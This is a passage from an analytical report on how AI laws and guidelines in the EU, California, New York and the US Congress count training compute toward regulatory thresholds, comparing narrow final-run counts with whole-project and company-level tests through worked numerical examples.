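Developers also make many post-trained variants of one base model. If several exceed a threshold, the Forum wants developers to report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. Developers may use their own overall evaluation to choose it. This avoids a lot of repetitive testing, but the best variant isn't necessarily the one that took the most compute.

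### Leaving out post-training as well

Heim and Koessler recommend an even narrower count that includes only pre-training. The scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pre-training, so in their view there is no empirical basis for a threshold on pre-training and post-training compute combined. They also expected post-training to add little to that total. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Finally, many companies fine-tune the same base model, and requiring each to measure and report every version would be a heavy burden.

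Yet they accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would account for this when setting the threshold and testing the finished model, rather than by adding the post-training operations to the total. This is partly reasonable, because a regulator would learn almost nothing about a 20-fold gain from a 1 per cent increase in the total. But if two models with the same pre-training can differ that much, the narrow figure doesn't rank them reliably either.

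Heim and Koessler also think the exact measuring method isn't critical, because the compute used for the largest pre-training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a little over eight weeks of growth offsets a 20 per cent undercount. But a post-training gain equivalent to 20 times the compute corresponds to more than two years of growth, so their argument applies much better to measurement error than to post-training.

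Lennart Heim also co-authored the European study, which came out a year later and does count post-training. This may not mean he changed his mind, because the study notes that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim. But the study also says they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models such as R1 arrived.

### What California and Congress count

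*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Heim and Koessler | California |
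|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not spelled out | Counted, with the 20 per cent exemption | Left out | Counted |
| Discarded experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Making reusable synthetic data | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |

The legislators didn't say whether abandoned runs, synthetic data or teacher models count toward the total. The word "include" allows for them, although "the original training run", in the singular, suggests a narrow count. The definition also lacks a method of calculation, so a developer near the threshold could pick whichever estimate is lower.

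It is also unclear how the law applies when one company modifies another's model. The modified model's compute total seems to include the first company's training run, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, to train the model. A small firm that fine-tuned another company's frontier model might therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

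California doesn't require developers to publish a model's total training compute. Their transparency reports must give such things as its release date, languages and intended uses. The compute figure only helps decide whom the law covers, so the public is unlikely to mistake it for development effort. Legislators used annual revenue of more than $500 million to identify large companies, which have additional duties.

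By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider how early and how simply developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. These criteria favour a narrow count, since a developer can plan its final run but can't know in advance how many experiments will fail.

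The original July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copied California's clause almost word for word, but replaced "material modifications" with "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. Under that definition, months of further pre-training might not qualify if deployment stayed the same, even though releasing parameters, which takes no training compute, would. The mismatch looks like a drafting accident, because the bill uses the same term to decide when a changed model needs a new disclosure. The problem is more obvious in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which shortens the clause to the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification" and doesn't mention fine-tuning or reinforcement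 learning.

The July bill also sorts developers by what they spend on AI development. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion over three years and a "very large" one at least $10 billion, with a revenue test for each. This spending includes development, training, security and evaluation, so it seems to include failed experiments. The drafters therefore counted compute narrowly for the model and spending broadly for the company, which is a sensible way to separate capability from effort. They were less careful about updates, because the regulator could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, and so couldn't make the later allowance for stronger post-training that Heim and Koessler suggest.

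Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the July clause may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers that the revised version and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would give the government, but it doesn't cover how each would count compute. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely keeps the state laws' definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

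The SAFE draft could require a broader count because it would let a federal agency limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". If the agency's compute limit counted only final training runs, a developer could stay within it while greatly expanding its experiments.

### Sharing research between models

The narrow count has a real advantage when several models benefit from the same research. Suppose a developer uses 12 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, then trains a large model with 9 × 10^25 and a small one with 1 × 10^25. The experiments helped with both. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the totals depend on how the developer shares out the research:

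| Method | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 9 | 1 |
| Research split equally | 15 | 7 |
| Research split in proportion to the final runs | 19.8 | 2.2 |
| All research charged to the small model, released first | 9 | 13 |

California's threshold is 10 in these units. Depending on how the research is divided between the models, the large model crosses it, the small model crosses it, or neither does. No division is obviously correct, so a rule that counted research would have to set an arbitrary one. Counting only the final runs avoids this problem and gives two identical models the same total even if one developer needed fifty trials and the other needed five.

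The narrow count fails as a measure of effort because it can leave out more than half of the compute a developer used. This developer used 22 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the final runs account for only 10 × 10^25. A note about what the figure excludes helps only if people repeat it, and commentators stopped repeating DeepSeek's note within weeks.

Counting only the compute that built the final model can also fail to flag capable models, which is its purpose. Counting the operations that updated a model's parameters captured most of what mattered when nearly all of the model's ability came from pre-training on human text. It captures less when a developer puts a lot of compute into a teacher model and then trains a small student on the teacher's saved answers. Under the test from Erben and colleagues, the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher and generate the answers,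 because other developers could reuse the answers.

But reusability is a poor measure of how much something adds to capability. A pre-trained base model is reusable too (DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base), and the study still counts the compute used to train it. Excluding reusable data would make more sense in an industry-wide total, where the same compute could be counted twice. A threshold applies to one model at a time, so that problem doesn't arise.

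The exclusion also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to rearrange its work. The compute a model uses to generate its own practice answers counts, so the developer could have a separate model generate them and then fine-tune on the results. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will encourage designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose, and they expect regulators to have to revisit their definitions often.

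## The European rule and its exceptions

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* takes a middle position on this problem. Providers, the companies that put a model on the market, start from all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities and then leave out a list of exempt activities. If a provider has one model write practice answers and trains another model on them, it must count the compute spent writing the answers, provided it keeps the answers private, but not the compute spent training the model that wrote them. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for such models began.

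The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

### Two definitions of training compute

The annex defines training compute for an ordinary general-purpose model as the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. It uses a broader measure, cumulative training compute, for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable models. Providers also use the broader measure to determine whether a model belongs in that class.

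Each definition has its own threshold. The Commission itself chose 10^23 FLOP as the usual sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. Many small developers have to check whether they meet this criterion, and the Commission wanted it to be simple.

Legislators wrote the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP into the Act, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, extends this to anything a provider does before deployment with the aim of making the model more capable. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic data. Generating data doesn't update any parameters, so the Commission could hardly have used the narrow definition here.

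However, the Commission changed the recital's emphasis. The recital's test depends on what an activity was intended to do, while the annex's test depends on whether the compute contributed to the model's capabilities, so a failed training run meets the first test but not the second.

### What providers must count

Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count because they update the model's parameters. If a provider trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, it must also count the compute used to generate that data, including data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

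The discarded samples can make up most of the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of equal length and then trains once on 10 of them. If one unit is one operation per parameter for every token in a sample, generation takes 2 × 100 = 200 units and training takes 6 × 10 = 60. The total under the European rule is 260. A provider that counted only training would report 60, and one that also counted generating the 10 chosen samples would report 80.

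Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the count, but their study carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The Commission's rule is harder to game on this point, because saving a model's practice answers to a file before training on them doesn't change the total, as long as the file stays private.

Providers must also count the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build on, such as those of V3-Base for R1. The same applies to models they merge. The annex has no equivalent of Erben and colleagues' exception, under which only the largest component counts.

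### What they may leave out

The Commission presents its exemptions as examples and warns that the list may change. It gives reasons for only some of them.

| Compute a provider need not count | Reason given in the annex |
|---|---|
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | It doesn't improve the model's capabilities |
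| Exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training teacher models | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | None |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | None |

Exempting public data makes sense for text that a provider collects from the web, where nobody can reliably separate human writing from a model's output, but much less sense for data that the provider generated itself. The annex doesn't distinguish between the two, so a provider could apparently lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data. Casper and colleagues had suggested a rule for open resources in general that would still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months.

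The exemption for failed experiments is hard to separate from the rule on discarded samples. Suppose a provider tries ten ways of prompting a model, generates 100 samples with each and trains only on samples from the best batch. It counts 100 samples if the other nine batches were failed experiments, but 1,000 if they were discarded data. The Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples could support the higher number, since the provider needed the other batches to know which was best.

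For teacher and auxiliary models, the annex exempts only the training, so running a teacher to produce private data still counts. Running a reward model to score a model's attempts probably counts too, because it contributes to capabilities and isn't on the list of exemptions.

The wording on teacher models is also confusing, because it exempts the compute used to train them even if the teacher and the student are the same model. Taken literally, this would let a provider call an earlier version of its model the teacher and leave out that version's pre-training compute. The Commission can't have meant this, since it also requires providers to include any compute that directly updated the model's parameters.

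### The 30 per cent margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training ends. Providers should document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Near the threshold, the 30% margin can determine which rules apply. If a provider estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, the top of which exceeds the threshold. A true total of 10^25 could be estimated as low as 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin covers estimation errors but doesn't allow a provider to leave out activities that count. Still, a provider with two defensible estimates, one on each side of 10^25, has a reason to prefer the lower one.

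A provider that assumes 30 per cent utilisation instead of measuring it may also understate its compute. *Thomson* (2026) reports a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Thomson-1.0-Large, a much smaller language model, based on the Commission's hardware-based formula. Its developers had measured utilisation at each stage while training a smaller version. If they had instead assumed 30 per cent throughout, the result would have been lower by a factor of about 2.2. With an error of that size, a provider whose true total was 2 × 10^25 FLOP would report about 9 × 10^24.

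A provider whose estimate exceeds the threshold must report it to the Commission to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe the method used. A 30 per cent margin does not justify that much precision, so the description is probably more useful than the figure.

### From the draft to the final text

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asked for comments on a draft, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The final text differs from it in several ways:

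| Point | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting principle | Activities that are part of training or feed directly into it | All compute that contributed to capabilities |
| Synthetic data | Counted | Counted only if not publicly accessible |
| Training teacher models | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5 per cent presumed valid | Overall error of up to 30 per cent |
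| Sign of a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The starting principle became broader after the draft, but new exemptions excluded much of what it added. The draft already excluded research, prototypes and small test runs because they come before the main pre-training run.

The draft was ambiguous about teacher models. A teacher that a developer trains specifically to produce data for a student arguably contributes to the student's training. Casper and colleagues had argued two months earlier that developers should count such teachers, and the draft could be read as supporting that view. But training a teacher could equally be one of the earlier activities that the draft excluded. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, complained in its response that it was unclear how far distillation counted. In the final text, the Commission therefore settled an open question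 in developers' favour rather than dropping a clear requirement to count teachers.

The Commission hasn't explained this decision in the guidelines. It did explain the higher threshold for general-purpose models, saying that several of the draft's reference models were unrepresentative because they were research projects by academic groups and other non-commercial bodies. A likely reason for exempting teacher models is that a student model's developer often can't find out how much compute another company used to train the teacher. The draft had a workable solution to a similar problem, which was to let providers make reasonable estimates for synthetic data from other companies' models. The difficulty also doesn't justify exempting a provider's own teacher models, because the provider can look up their compute.

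The final guidelines also broaden the estimate that providers make before the main run. It now covers the whole cumulative amount of compute, including planned post-training. In the draft, it covered only pre-training compute, because providers might not yet know how large the cumulative total would be.

The draft's lower threshold may still influence how developers classify their models. *EngGPT2* (2026) adds up the training phases of a language model, reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and concludes that it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk. That total exceeds the draft's threshold for a general-purpose model but not the final one. The classification could still be correct, because the Commission allows exceptions for models with unusually general abilities.

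### An invented project

A hypothetical example shows what the rule covers. A developer trains a model using its own teacher model. The compute amounts are invented and given in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold is 10.

| Activity | Compute used | Parameter updates only | Cumulative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
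| Generating private synthetic data | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Generating published synthetic data | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Training a reward model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 7 | 9 |

The developer used 40 units but stays below the threshold with a count of 9. If it had kept all its synthetic data private, its count would be 11, and it would have to notify the Commission.

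Leaving out the 8 units of experiments is consistent with the Commission's aim of measuring what contributed to capability. But the teacher's training should count under the general principle, because it produced the abilities that the student learned to imitate, and the Commission offers no argument for the exception. The same objection applies to the reward model, although it involves much less compute in this example. A court could also find that training a teacher solely to improve one student is the kind of activity recital 111 describes.

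The guidelines limit how far a developer can exploit the exemption. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so it would probably treat DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), goes further and reads the guidelines to mean that distilled versions are judged by the compute of the larger original. If this is right, a provider can't escape the rules by shrinking a model that already exceeds the threshold. But a student with its own large pre-training run, like the one in the table, seems to be a new model, and the teacher exemption would then apply in full.

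The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, for example because it is as capable as the most advanced models. This would be the natural way to deal with a strong student of an exempt teacher, but the Commission would first have to notice and assess the model, which is work that the threshold was supposed to reduce.

### Enforcement since August 2026

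The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He writes that the requests show the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The European Commission can now impose fines, but it describes informal "technical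 compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. It doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025.

The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office also has no independent technical way to confirm a reported total, a gap that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds in every compute-threshold regime it considers.

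A developer just below the threshold gets the least routine scrutiny, because it has no duty to notify the Commission. It normally has to keep technical documentation and provide it on request, and the European Commission says this documentation includes the computational resources used. But the Act waives this duty for providers of free and open-source models unless the model has systemic risk. The imaginary developer with a count of 9 could therefore release its model openly without keeping this documentation. Under the guidelines, it should still record how it reached its estimate, and the AI Office could ask for that record, but the guidelines aren't binding.

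## The case for counting the whole project or the whole developer

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would have the hypothetical developer in the last section report all 40 units of its compute instead of 9. In their 2025 paper, which also criticised the published cost of DeepSeek-V3, they propose seven principles for lawmakers who want to tie legal duties to cost or compute. They want accounting rules that developers can't easily game, that don't discourage safety work, and that companies and governments can apply consistently.

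### What a whole-project count includes

The basic rule is to count all the compute a developer used to produce the finished system, including compute for teacher models, reward models, synthetic data and failed trials.

The main argument for a broader count is that it is harder to game. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer near the threshold could lower its total by using less compute to train a student model and more to train the teacher. When both steps count, moving compute between them does not change the total. A whole-project count is also much closer to what most readers think "the cost" of a model means.

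Casper and colleagues would leave open resources that anyone can use for free out of the count. A developer often can't find out how much compute went into them, and because its rivals can use them too, they reveal little about its own effort. But this exception makes the count a worse predictor of capability. If open models qualify, a company that fine-tunes one would report only the compute for fine-tuning, whereas the European Commission would also include the original pre-training.

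The exception doesn't extend to resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for instance within six months. Otherwise a company could train a teacher model, publish it, and use it the following week as a public resource without counting the compute used to train it. A developer could still wait for the period to run out, but the delay would put it at a disadvantage. If the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, they double in six months. The rule would also need to cover releases by sister companies, or a group could have one subsidiary publish the teacher and another train the student.

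Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risk. Suppose a developer has used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and is considering another 0.3 × 10^25 on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. If red-teaming counted, it would take the project past 10^26 FLOP and could bring new legal duties, so the developer would have a reason to skip it. The Commission exempts red-teaming too, but it counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exclude such training if it had no other purpose.

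### Itemised reports and two triggers

Casper and colleagues want developers to list each part of a project separately in their reports. This matters at least as much as the choice of what to count, because readers can then add up the parts relevant to their question and compare two companies on the same basis, even if the companies use different rules for their headline totals.

They would also set separate triggers for cost and compute, since neither reliably indicates the other. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP cost about $5.6 million, and 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million. If the price of computing halved, the 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $85 million and fall below a $100 million trigger, despite using the same amount of compute. A developer that pays thousands of people to write training data, by contrast, has high costs and modest compute.

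Which models a law covers depends heavily on how it combines compute and cost thresholds. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), critics expected falling prices to push more and more models over that threshold. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Requiring both conditions narrows a law's coverage as computing gets cheaper. A law that required only one of them would cover more models, including some that are expensive for reasons unrelated to risk.

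### Objections to counting the whole project

Shared research is the hardest problem. In an earlier example, a developer spent 12 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments that helped with both a large model and a small one, and every way of dividing the experiments between them was arbitrary. The developer could instead count the full amount toward both, which would bring the large model to 21 × 10^25 FLOP and the small one to 13 × 10^25. The double counting would do no harm as long as nobody added the two totals together. But the small model, whose own training took 1 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed 10^26 almost entirely because of the shared research. That seems a poor way to decide which models need testing. The problem is much smaller in an itemised report, where the developer can list shared research on its own line and name the models that benefited.

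Research also carries over from one generation of models to the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a new architecture, then trains a smaller model with that architecture. They ask whether the smaller model should also count as above the threshold, and how to treat models built on later discoveries. "Everything upstream" has no natural starting point in a case like this. Lawmakers could set a cutoff date, but it would be as arbitrary as the six-month window for open resources.

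A whole-project count makes some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's other puzzles easier to resolve. They ask whether to count compute twice when a run fails partway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether to count a new technique that turns out to add nothing. If the aim is to measure effort, the answer to both is yes, because the chips performed the computation in each case. Only a narrow count requires someone to decide which operations mattered.

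Itemised reports could also expose trade secrets, because a rival would learn a lot from seeing how a developer divides its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. To avoid this, developers could send the full list to a regulator and publish only the total. California already lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents that its law makes them publish. According to the text in AGORA, the developer must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. New York's law has the same provision. If only the total were published, readers outside government would have to trust it, but they would still have a figure for the whole project, which DeepSeek did not give for V3.

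Counting more of the work could also burden developers and regulators. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit unclear definitions and regulators to respond with audits, which would take up a lot of both sides' time without improving safety much. A complete record of every experiment would be tedious to compile, but a threshold rule rarely requires one. A developer whose final training run alone used more than 10^26 FLOP already knows that the rule applies. An H800 running at peak speed for a year does about 4.7 × 10^22 operations, so a company with 1,000 of them can't exceed 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, however it counts. Detailed accounts matter only for developers in between, and even they could estimate small items roughly.

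The exemption for safety work is easier to abuse than the others because much of post-training makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions helps it refuse harmful requests and also makes it a better assistant. Erben and colleagues count all safety training for this reason. Casper and colleagues partly address the problem by exempting only work that serves solely to reduce risk, so mixed work counts toward the total. But someone still has to judge the developer's stated purpose, and the developer knows far more about that purpose than an auditor does. A safer exemption would cover only testing, which doesn't change the model's parameters, though some training done only for safety would then count toward the total.

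### Measuring the developer instead of the model

A regulator could avoid dividing research compute between models by counting all the compute a developer uses. In the shared-research example, the developer used 22 × 10^25 FLOP on its experiments and two final runs, and that total is the same whichever model the experiments are assigned to.

Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI discuss the weaknesses of adding up pre-training and post-training compute in a joint article. One of their suggestions is to regulate organisations, which they say would avoid arguments over the exact definition of each kind of compute. They don't propose a specific test of size, and they also suggest better compute metrics, broader testing and rules for particular applications. They don't want to abandon compute figures, which developers can roughly plan before training and others can audit afterwards.

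Ball and Ramakrishnan make the case in much more detail. They would apply the law to companies at the frontier and have its duties cover all of each company's activities, including its security and its internal use of models. They compare this with American banking and insurance, where products change quickly and regulators often set requirements based on an institution's size. Medicines change slowly, so regulating each product makes more sense there.

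The best evidence that advocates of company-level triggers give against model-level ones is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. A test based on the company would have applied to OpenAI regardless of which model it released. It also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in its models.

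Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative rule for anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act had a similar test with a lower threshold, $1 billion over three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that lawmakers could choose another amount, or count only spending on compute. Total research and development spending includes failed experiments, but it also includes salaries, so two companies with the same budget may have used very different amounts of compute.

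A company could try to split its spending among several legal entities to keep each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking regulators, for instance, check whether firms are under common control. There are also so few frontier developers that an artificial split would be easy to spot.

If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a spending test would miss the small developers that make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good solution, but they argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

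Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft still has a boundary problem, though in a different form. It covers work on models with broad abilities, so a company with both general and specialised models would have to decide which experiments belong to which. The draft also doesn't specify when a company "spends" money on equipment. If a company buys $3 billion of chips, uses them for four years and counts the purchase when it pays, it exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the first year. If it spreads the cost evenly, it spends $750 million a year on chips and may never reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an example, and accountants have standard ways of settling such questions, but a real statute would have to choose one.

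Development is also hard to separate from serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a law should define training compute if models keep learning after release. The same question would arise for a company-wide total of research and development compute, because the same chips could be used to serve a customer and improve the model at once.

### Revenue tests in California and New York

California and New York both use a company-level test, but it measures revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, while smaller ones have to provide a shorter report.

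During negotiations over the Californian bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Revenue is a rough stand-in for resources here, since the state's yearly review of the definition is meant to keep it aimed at "well-resourced" frontier developers.

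New York's original bill used a test much closer to development effort. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also had a clause on distilled models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that this spending test could cover different companies than California's revenue test. New York has since replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

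The change to revenue makes the law easier to apply, because companies already calculate their revenue and many publish it. But revenue is a very poor measure of development effort. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could use enormous amounts of compute and still count as small. A phone maker with $50 billion in sales would count as large after training a single model above the compute threshold, even if it did hardly any other AI research. The original test, which added up spending on training frontier models, might also have missed small experiments and failed projects.

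Neither state applies the revenue test on its own. A developer must first train, or begin training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and both laws define that total in the same words. A company whose models stay below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier developer, however high its revenue. Any weakness in how a developer counts its model's compute therefore also weakens the company-level test.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, but not spending or compute, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The office that will run the scheme could add these without a new law, because it can impose further reporting requirements by regulation, according to Morrison Foerster. An annual figure for research and development compute would be a modest addition. MiniMax and Z.ai have already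 reported their company-wide spending on such compute in their share prospectuses, which shows that a developer can produce this kind of figure.

### One project under the different rules

The table compares the rules for counting a model's compute. "Not mentioned" means the rule doesn't address the question, so a developer could argue for either answer. The table has no column for Heim and Koessler, who would count only pre-training.

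| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not spelled out | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Left out if reusable | Counted | Not mentioned | Counted |
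| Training reward models | Not mentioned | Depends on the case | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training teacher models | Not mentioned | Left out if the teacher's outputs are reusable | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Experiments and failed runs | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training only to reduce risk | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted | Counted | Left out |

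The entry for reward models under Erben and colleagues follows from their two questions. A reward model that other developers could use would fail both. A reward model that a developer trains on its own model's latest attempts might pass the second, because it depends on that model's current state.

In a hypothetical project, compute is measured in units of 10^25 FLOP. The developer trained its own teacher and reward models, used no open resources and did no work solely to reduce risk.

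| Activity | Final model only | European Commission | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Post-training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward models | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Teacher training | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 54.5 |

All three totals exceed the European threshold, which is 1 in these units, so the developer has to notify the Commission whichever boundary it uses. If it applies the exemptions, however, the notification would give only about a sixth of the compute that went into the project.

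The threshold in California and New York is 10 units. Only the whole-project total exceeds it, and neither state has adopted a whole-project count. A developer that reads the definition narrowly would count 8 units and conclude that it hasn't trained a frontier model, in which case its revenue wouldn't matter. A broader reading could add some or all of the other 46.5 units.

A spending test might well apply to the same developer. At V3's price per operation, 54.5 units would cost about $920 million. If the developer did all the work in one year, salaries and data would probably bring its spending above the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft.

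The project also gives some idea of how much the safety exemption could distort a whole-project count. To get down to 10^26 by relabelling, the developer would have to describe 44.5 of its 54.5 units as work done only to reduce risk, which an auditor would be unlikely to believe. A developer whose project totalled 10.5 units would need to relabel only half a unit.

The choice of boundary affects legal duties only when a project's size puts a legal threshold between the totals. If every amount in the table were twice as large, all three totals would exceed the American threshold as well. If every amount were a tenth as large, none would reach the American threshold, but the European one would fall between the Commission's total of 0.9 and the whole-project total of 5.45. The whole-project total is 6.8 times the total for the final model alone, so if a developer's projects grew fourfold a year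 with the same mix of activities, a whole-project count would cross any given threshold about 17 months before a count of the final model did.

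## How much compute goes to experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

In the last invented project, training the final model took 8 of 54.5 units of compute, or about 15 per cent. The proportion seems to be similar at real companies. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

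| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Releases counted | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

### Where the estimates come from

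OpenAI has not published these figures. Epoch AI took its total from press reports about documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter of the year were still projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for running them for customers, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. That $1 billion was the part of a larger research bill that OpenAI charged to 2024. Epoch assumed the bill was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion and the research and development total $5 billion. With a four-year spread, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7 per cent.

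Epoch also had to estimate what the final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, a very large language model, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values together give about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer because they come from the prospectuses for the companies' Hong Kong share listings. Epoch still had to estimate the cost of their final runs, which it did by converting each released model's training compute into dollars:

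cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most models, the calculation used a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Under those assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

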